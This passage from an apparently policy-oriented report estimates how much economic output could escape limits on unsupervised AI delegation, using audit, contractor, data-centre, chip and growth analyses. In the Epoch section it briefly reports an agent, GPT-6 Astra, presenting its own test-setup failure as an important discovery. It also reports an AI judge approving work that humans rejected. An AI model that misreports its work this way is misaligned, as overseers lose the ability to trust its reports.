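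Firms adapt to what auditors measure. Kleven and colleagues cite a study from Ecuador, where the tax authority confronted firms with evidence of undeclared sales. The firms admitted to more sales but also claimed higher costs, which cancelled most of the extra tax. An insurer that knows auditors check how long each approval takes could tell its reviewers to leave each file open for ten minutes.

The insurer's managers may not know about all the delegation either. Bonney and colleagues found that workers sometimes use AI in firms that have not adopted it. If a reviewer let an agent on her home PC write her assessments, the approval records at work would still look convincing.

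The cost of auditing large firms seems manageable. If an audit took 1,000 hours and each of the 21,041 large American firms had one every three years, the audits would require about 4,400 full-time auditors. Auditing each of the country's 6.4 million smaller employers for just 40 hours every three years would require more than 50,000. Many large companies already pay accountants to examine their books, and those accountants could also check delegation, although an auditor paid by the client has a reason to check less thoroughly.

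### Very small firms with large revenues

Large firms do most of the economy's work partly because most work has needed many people. If one person with 50 agents could do what a department does now, output could move to small firms that auditors would never visit. A one-person firm also has no employees who might report it.

A few young companies already earn far more per employee than usual. In July 2025 the Swedish company Lovable, whose AI tool builds websites and apps, announced annual recurring revenue of $100 million with 45 employees. Gamma, an American maker of presentation software, announced the same revenue that November with about 50. That is at least $2 million per employee, compared with an average of about $450,000 at large American firms, based on figures from the SBA Office of Advocacy.

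These companies became famous because they are unusual, and both sell AI products while demand for them is very high. They also used models from outside providers, and those providers took part of their revenue and could have cut them off. They are evidence that a small team can sell to millions of people, but they don't show that small firms in general are replacing large ones.

If agents let tiny firms compete with large ones, turnover per worker in the smallest firms should rise closer to that in large firms. According to official statistics, turnover per worker at the start of 2025 was about £86,000 in British businesses with no employees, £169,000 in those with one to nine employees, and £240,000 in those with 250 or more. The data leave out turnover in finance, so the true figure for large firms is probably higher.

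The number of tiny firms is a much weaker sign. Britain gained about 200,000 businesses without employees in 2024 but had fewer than in 2020. Statisticians estimate most of that count from a household survey. In the United States, the number of such businesses nearly doubled between 1997 and 2022, before agents were useful. The 29.8 million American businesses without employees took in $1.7 trillion in 2022, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. That is an average of $57,000 each and only about 3% of all business receipts. Because these figures appear years late, a rapid change in 2026 would not show up in them yet.

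Kwon and colleagues found that business became more concentrated in large firms throughout a century that included the spread of electricity, computers and the internet. Agents may be different, but a large firm can use them too, and it has customers, data and capital that a newcomer lacks.

A regulator could define "large" by revenue or by the number of decisions a firm makes, in case most delegation sits in firms with few employees. Lovable would fall below an audit threshold of 250 employees but above one of $50 million in revenue. Neither threshold would cover a million one-person firms with revenue of $500,000 each, which together would take in $500 billion.

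### Contractors that delegate without limit

A large firm could also keep AI delegation out of its own records by outsourcing the work. The insurer might hire a six-person claims-handling company that runs unsupervised agents on its own server and sends back recommendations. The insurer's staff would approve them, and an auditor who looked only at the insurer would see human decisions and a bill for professional services.

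Large organisations already buy a great deal from small ones. In the 2024 fiscal year, small businesses received 28.8% of the US government's contract spending. If a limit made in-house delegation expensive, large organisations would probably outsource more, and figures on output by firm size would then overstate how much of the work large firms do.

Auditors could detect such a contractor from its prices. If a clerk costs $30 an hour and needs ten minutes per claim, human review costs $5 per claim. A contractor that charges $1 is either losing money or not having people review the claims. Auditors could also look for large firms whose staff numbers fall while their spending on outside services rises, and for contractors with very high revenue per employee.

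Another check could work like value-added tax, where the buyer and the seller both record each sale and the tax authority can compare their records. Kleven and colleagues describe a study in Chile in which the threat of an audit changed firms' reporting much less on sales that both sides recorded, which suggests that the double record was already deterring evasion. A limit on delegation could likewise require both the insurer and the contractor to report how many claims passed between them and who reviewed them.

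This would work less well than it does for tax. A buyer usually wants its purchases on record so it can reclaim the tax, while the insurer and its contractor both gain if nobody mentions the agents. It would be more effective to make the insurer responsible for its contractor's supervision and require it to obtain the right to inspect. Since January 2025, EU law has required banks and insurers to include audit rights in contracts with technology suppliers that support their critical functions. The insurer would then lose money or its permit if the contractor cheated. The duty becomes harder to enforce with each additional subcontractor, especially if one is abroad and sells the same service to hundreds of clients.

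### Private data centres

Outsiders can find it as hard to see what a large company runs in its own data centre as what a freelancer runs in a garage. Epoch AI's researchers specialise in estimating computing capacity, yet their range for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 runs from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, because they can't tell how Google divides its chips between its AI lab, its cloud customers and its other products. It would be even harder for outsiders to work out how many of those chips run unsupervised agents.

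An inspector knows where a data centre is. It has an owner with assets, a large electricity bill, suppliers who know what they delivered, and technicians who might talk to inspectors. A regulator with a legal right to enter can demand the records and compare them with the machines. A garage might contain the same kind of server, but an inspector would first need a reason to go there.

Legislation would have to grant that right to enter, and it might exempt some of the largest users. Armed forces and intelligence agencies could delegate many important decisions, and governments rarely let ordinary inspectors into their systems. Kulveit and colleagues include states among the institutions that could come to need people less, so exempting them would leave part of the problem unaddressed.

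Surprise inspections would be the best test of whether large firms were hiding delegation. If inspectors chose firms at random and often found servers or agents missing from the official records, announced audits would be misleading. A regulator could also ask chip sellers for delivery records and look for companies that own far more hardware than their declared work needs. Some of these companies would have an innocent explanation, such as idle GPUs, which VentureBeat's survey found in most companies.

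## How much output could move beyond the limits

Even if auditors covered every large firm, some freelancers and small companies would keep running unsupervised agents. The larger their share of the economy, the more this would weaken a limit. The escape share is the share of economic output produced through delegation that breaks a limit undetected.

None of the researchers cited so far has estimated the escape share, and no official survey collects the data needed to estimate it. The calculation below is this report's own illustration. Good evidence supports some of its inputs, but others are close to guesses, so the results are too uncertain to quote as findings.

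### A formula with four factors

The estimate multiplies four fractions:

escape share = computer work × agent ability × unaudited operators × rule-breaking

Suppose that 40% of a country's output comes from work people do on a computer. If self-hosted agents can do a fifth of that work unsupervised, they could produce 8% of output. If a quarter of that 8% comes from operators outside routine audit, those operators account for 2% of output. If 30% of that 2% comes from operators who break the rule, 0.6% of output escapes the limits.

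Higher but still plausible inputs give a very different answer:

0.46 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.60 ≈ 8%

In a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of the US economy, the two results are about $180 billion and $2.5 trillion a year. The table starts from the low inputs and raises one factor at a time.

| Factor | Low input | High input | Escape share if only this factor is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer work | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.7% |
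| Agent ability | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.8% |
| Unaudited operators | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.2% |
| Rule-breaking | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.2% |

Agent ability matters most. It has the widest range, and it is also changing the fastest.

### How much work happens on a computer

The first factor comes from *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020), a pandemic-era study that found people could do 37% of American jobs entirely at home. Those jobs paid 46% of all wages. Dingel and Neiman used surveys of what each occupation involves. They ruled out jobs that require operating vehicles or mostly involve walking, for example, as Economics Observatory explains.

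An agent could not do every job that a person could do at home. The 37% includes most teachers and some doctors. Quartz reports that education has the highest share of any industry, at 83%, and that the researchers consider their overall figure an upper bound. A school would find it hard to replace its teachers with agents without anyone noticing.

Wages are also only about 60% of American output. If only pay counted, computer work's 46% share of wages would be about 28% of output. The inputs of 0.40 and 0.46 assume that most of the profit from this work counts too. But the study leaves out computer work in jobs that people can't do entirely at home, such as a builder's quotes and invoices. These errors partly cancel out, and even an input of 0.28 would only reduce the low result from 0.6% to 0.4%.

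### What agents can do without supervision

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* is the most useful test for the second factor because it uses real jobs that clients paid for. It covers 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, including animations, floor plans and data analysis. The typical project took a person 11.5 hours. Human experts compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

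When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November. Some of the increase comes from better test setups, such as adding a second agent to criticise the first one's work, but operators who host their own models can copy those setups.

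Neither set of results includes an open-weight model. If the best open-weight models trail by about six months on real work, they should now be close to Fable 5's 15.8%. Models that fit on a gaming card, with a lag of 10 to 12 months, would score roughly 2.5% to 4%. So an ability of 0.20 is slightly too high for a good private server today and far too high for a gaming PC.

The index may also understate how much people can delegate. It excludes physical work, work that involves talking to clients, and projects whose results take a long time to judge, but it contains little of the repetitive office work that suits agents best. A firm that processes thousands of similar claims can adjust its agent until it handles most of them well. Long tasks are not necessarily a barrier either. The Center for AI Safety found that success on the index's projects did not fall as the time a person needed went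 up, whereas it did fall in METR's software tests.

A bigger problem for an unsupervised operator is knowing which results are good. An agent that succeeds on 41% of projects delivers bad work on the other 59%, and the operator can't tell which is which without checking. When the Center for AI Safety tried to automate the checking, its AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted only 6.25%. Human judges would therefore have rejected at least 65% of the work the AI judge approved. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, and the AI judge would have had to open the 3D model to see that the picture didn't match it.

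Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work support the same conclusion. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models met 65% of the standards Epoch sets for its employees. The paper counts this as failure because an employee who submitted such work would have to redo it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important discovery about the models. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six newer models met the standard for employees either.

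Epoch AI had already removed making basic charts from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. The organisation now partly automates that step. Agents will probably improve this way in most offices, becoming reliable enough at one task after another that nobody needs to check their work.

An input of 0.60 is higher than the best closed model's score on the Remote Labor Index. But the top score rose more than sixteenfold in just over a year, so downloaded models could reach 0.60 within a few years.

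### Who is outside routine audit, and who would break the rule

Firms with fewer than 500 employees produce a little under half of American GDP, but regulators already inspect many of them, such as a bank with 200 employees. The low input of 0.25 accounts for these inspected firms, while 0.50 accounts for large firms that pass work to small contractors.

The fourth factor is the hardest to estimate, because nobody has enforced a general limit on delegation. People break comparable rules at rates ranging from about 15% for car insurance among American drivers to 55% for tax on income that nobody else reports to the tax authority. The inputs of 0.30 and 0.60 cover the upper part of that range because an unsupervised agent is easier to hide than a car and often saves more money.

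Small firms also have more reason than large ones to avoid a rule that involves paperwork. Small businesses earn $265 in revenue for every dollar that federal paperwork costs them, while large ones earn $572, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Paperwork therefore costs small businesses about twice as much relative to their revenue.

The formula also leaves out the rate of AI adoption, which would lower the result. It assumes that operators delegate everything their agents can do, but most businesses don't yet use AI. The American firms that used it in early 2026 employed about a third of workers. If only those firms delegated everything their agents can do, the low result would fall from 0.6% to 0.2%. More firms will adopt agents over time, so the higher figures describe a possible future better than 2026.

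### Which sectors would leak most

National averages don't show the large differences between sectors, and they can mislead because each factor applies only to the work left after the previous one. For example, small firms might produce nearly half of all output but much less of the output that agents could take over. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy, small firms' share of output in 2004 ranged from 18% in information to 85% in "other services", which includes repair shops and hairdressers.

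The inputs in the next table are assumptions, chosen to fit the evidence on each sector and what open-weight models might soon be able to do.

| Sector | Computer work | Agent ability | Unaudited operators | Rule-breaking | Escape share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 8% |
| Marketing | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 8% |
| Professional services | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 4% |
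| Construction | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1% |
| Finance | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.5% |
| Health | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.2% |

Open-weight models come closest to closed ones in software. Ruby on Rails (2026), a project that makes tools for building websites, tested 12 models on coding tasks. The open-weight Kimi K3 succeeded 90% of the time and the best closed model 92%. Mozilla reports a wider but still modest gap on real software problems, where Kimi K3 scored 81.2 and Fable 5 scored 86.6, though most scores in that comparison come from the companies that sell the models. Programs are also easier to check automatically than most work, because a programmer can write tests that show whether the code runs correctly, and this makes it more practical to leave an agent working alone.

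Less of the harder software work could be delegated. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a set of very difficult tasks in fields including software engineering, finance and law, on which the best model scored 12%. A freelancer who builds simple websites could therefore delegate far more than one who designs banking systems.

Another reason marketing is easy to hand over is that even the weak agents of 2025 had, according to Scale Labs, some success with advertisements, logos, sound effects and written reports. A poor advertisement also does less damage than a faulty contract, so a small agency may be willing to publish work that nobody has checked. Agents still fail at more demanding projects. For example, the Center for AI Safety judged that a client would have rejected Fable 5's 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

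Professional services include lawyers, accountants and engineers. CEPR reports that most jobs in the sector could be done at home, and many of these professionals work in small practices. Lawyers can lose their licence, but consultants and translators usually don't have one, so the 4% average probably combines a low figure for law firms with a much higher one for consultants and translators.

Finance would leak less than construction on these assumptions, although it involves almost four times as much computer work. Large, closely supervised firms do most of the work in finance. Construction has many small builders whom no auditor would visit, and they could use agents for quotes, schedules and invoices. Their businesses would still depend on human workers, since they need people to lay the bricks.

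Much of the work in health care is physical, and doctors and hospitals need permits. Most of the computer work that an agent could take over is administration, such as billing, and much of that is done in organisations that auditors can reach.

A sector's effect on the national total also depends on its size. If software made up 5% of the economy, an escape share of 8% there would add only 0.4 percentage points to the total.

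### Comparison with the shadow economy

Many people already conceal otherwise legal work from the authorities, usually to avoid taxes or regulations. The economists Leandro Medina and Friedrich Schneider estimated in 2018 that this shadow economy averaged about 32% of GDP across 158 countries between 1991 and 2015, and about 8% in the United States. They inferred its size from indirect signs such as the demand for cash, and some other economists think this method overestimates it.

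The high result for the escape share is about the same as their American estimate. The United States still collects most of the tax it is owed, which suggests that a limit on delegation could also achieve much of its purpose with 8% of output outside it. Hidden income and hidden delegation would overlap only partly, since a marketing agency, for example, could report every dollar it earns and still let an agent do all its work.

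Hidden businesses in the shadow economy usually stay small. A builder who takes cash can't hire 200 people or advertise widely without attracting attention. Agents weaken that restriction, since an operator can double output by buying another server. A limit on delegation could also fail because competition from unsupervised agents pushes other firms to drop their own human workers. Tax evaders take some revenue from the state, but they rarely force honest firms to copy them.

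Output may also be the wrong thing to measure, because the escape share can understate how many decisions have moved beyond human control. When agents sharply lower the price of a service, its share of GDP can shrink even while agents make more of the decisions. If a translation that used to cost $100 now costs $5, the same number of unsupervised translations adds only a twentieth as much to measured output.

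### Whether enough chips exist

The estimate would be too high if there weren't enough private hardware to do the work. Checking this requires converting the work into tokens. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* notes that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens.

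The United States has about 160 million workers. If they were all equally productive, 0.6% of output would be the work of about 1 million people, and agents would need 0.8 to 8 trillion tokens a day to do it. The high result, 8% of output, would be the work of about 13 million people, and agents would need roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

Epoch AI's estimate of 500 million tokens per second, for very long inputs, covers about 40% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025. If the remaining chips were equally efficient, 1% of world capacity could produce:

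1% × 500 million ÷ 40% × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.1 trillion tokens a day

With inputs of 25,000 tokens, typical for coding agents, the result is about 13 trillion. So if companies and individuals kept 1% of the world's capacity on their own premises, that would probably be enough for the low result in the United States, but usually not for the high one. The 29% of capacity outside the five largest owners could produce at least 31 trillion tokens a day, but much of it belongs to companies that inspectors could easily find.

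This shortage of private hardware may not last. If capacity keeps growing 3.4-fold a year, the same 1% would produce nearly twelve times as many tokens after two years. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates from the expected supply of memory that chips made from 2025 to 2027 could run about 1.9 billion agents at once on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model. One per cent of those agents, or 19 million, could work as many hours as 80 million full-time employees.

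The same chips could run far fewer agents on today's best models. Li and Bye estimate that those agents would do as many hours of work as 140 to 700 million full-time employees, compared with 8 billion for DeepSeek. Operators who accept a less capable model can therefore get much more work out of a small amount of hardware. Li and Bye also warn that companies may build more capacity than anyone wants to use. If that happened, second-hand servers could become cheap, which would make self-hosting more affordable.

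All these conversions are very uncertain. When Epoch AI used similar methods to estimate how many human workers OpenAI's chips could match in 2025, its central figure was 7 million, with a 90% range of 400,000 to around 300 million. Even so, the calculation gives no strong reason to think that a chip shortage would keep the escape share below 1%, and within a few years a shortage may not keep it below 8% either.

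### How quickly the share could grow

A small escape share would matter more if the firms that ignored the limit grew faster than the rest. Suppose that they start with 5% of output, so the ratio of their output to everyone else's, or their odds, is 5 ÷ 95 = 0.053. If their output grows by a factor of 1 + g relative to other firms each year, then after t years:

odds = 0.053 × (1 + g)^t

escape share = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

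For example, g is 10% if the escaping firms grow by 13.3% a year and all other firms by 3%, because 1.133 ÷ 1.03 = 1.10.

| Relative growth advantage (g) | Share after 5 years | Share after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| −1.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| 3.8% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| 10% | 7.8% | 12% |
| 30% | 16% | 42% |

The first row shows what would happen if firms that escaped the limit did no better than small American firms have in the past. From 1998 to 2014, small firms' output grew 1.4% a year and large firms' output grew 2.5%, so small firms' share of GDP fell from 48.0% to 43.5%, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *Advocacy Releases “Small Business GDP, 1998–2014”*. Small firms were at a disadvantage in that period, and a firm that ignored the limit would have to overcome that disadvantage before gaining any share.

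The 3.8% comes from RAND, which modeled the whole economy between 2025 and 2045 and found that embracing AI agents could make an economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. This is only a rough guide to g, because individual firms can outgrow their competitors by far more than one economy outgrows another.

With a 30% advantage, escaping firms would produce half of all output after a little over 11 years, compared with 31 years with a 10% advantage. If they started with 0.6% of output, the same 30% advantage would give them about 8% after ten years.

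### What would slow the growth

A growth advantage of 30% a year is hard to sustain. Suppose a translation agency spends $80 on agents and $20 on human review for every job. A rival that skips the review can charge 20% less and will win some customers. But next year the price difference is still 20%, and the customers who care most about price have already moved. To keep growing faster than the agency, the rival needs its price advantage to widen.

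Falling AI prices could increase the percentage saved by skipping review. If the agents' cost fell from $80 to $10 and review still cost $20, skipping review would save the agency 67% of its costs instead of 20%. Obeying a limit on delegation would therefore become more expensive relative to total costs as agents became cheaper, unless agencies also found ways to review work more efficiently.

Quality, though, favors the agency that obeys the limit, because it can buy the best closed model. If open-weight models are at Fable 5's level on the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 produces acceptable work about 2.6 times as often as they do. The agency that obeys also has a person who can catch bad translations before the client sees them. This advantage would be largest for difficult work and would disappear for any task that both models do well.

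Growth also makes a firm easier to find. A company with $5 million in revenue that grew 34% a year would pass $50 million in about eight years. By then it would probably have large clients that ask about its methods, and it would be big enough for routine audits. An operator could avoid this by running many small companies, but each would need its own bank account and customers. Total output beyond the limits could also grow if thousands of new freelancers started using unsupervised agents, even if none became large.

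The growth formula leaves out firms that obey the limit at first and then change their minds. Suppose that escaping firms have no growth advantage at all, but that 2% of the remaining output moves to unsupervised agents each year because its producers copy their rivals. After ten years, the escape share would rise from 5% to:

1 − 0.95 × 0.98^10 ≈ 22%

This is almost twice the result of a 10% growth advantage. A regulator might therefore do more good by reassuring law-abiding firms that it will punish cheats than by trying to stop a few cheats from growing.

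Enforcement doesn't have to catch everyone to keep the share stable. If the authorities close down a fraction of the escaping firms each year and nobody replaces them, the fraction needed to cancel their growth advantage is:

g ÷ (1 + g)

That is 9% a year for a 10% advantage and 23% for a 30% advantage. A regulator could perhaps manage 9% among firms that leave records with clients, banks and former employees. Even 9% would be difficult among anonymous operators with no staff, and an owner who still has the server and a copy of the weights can easily replace a closed business.
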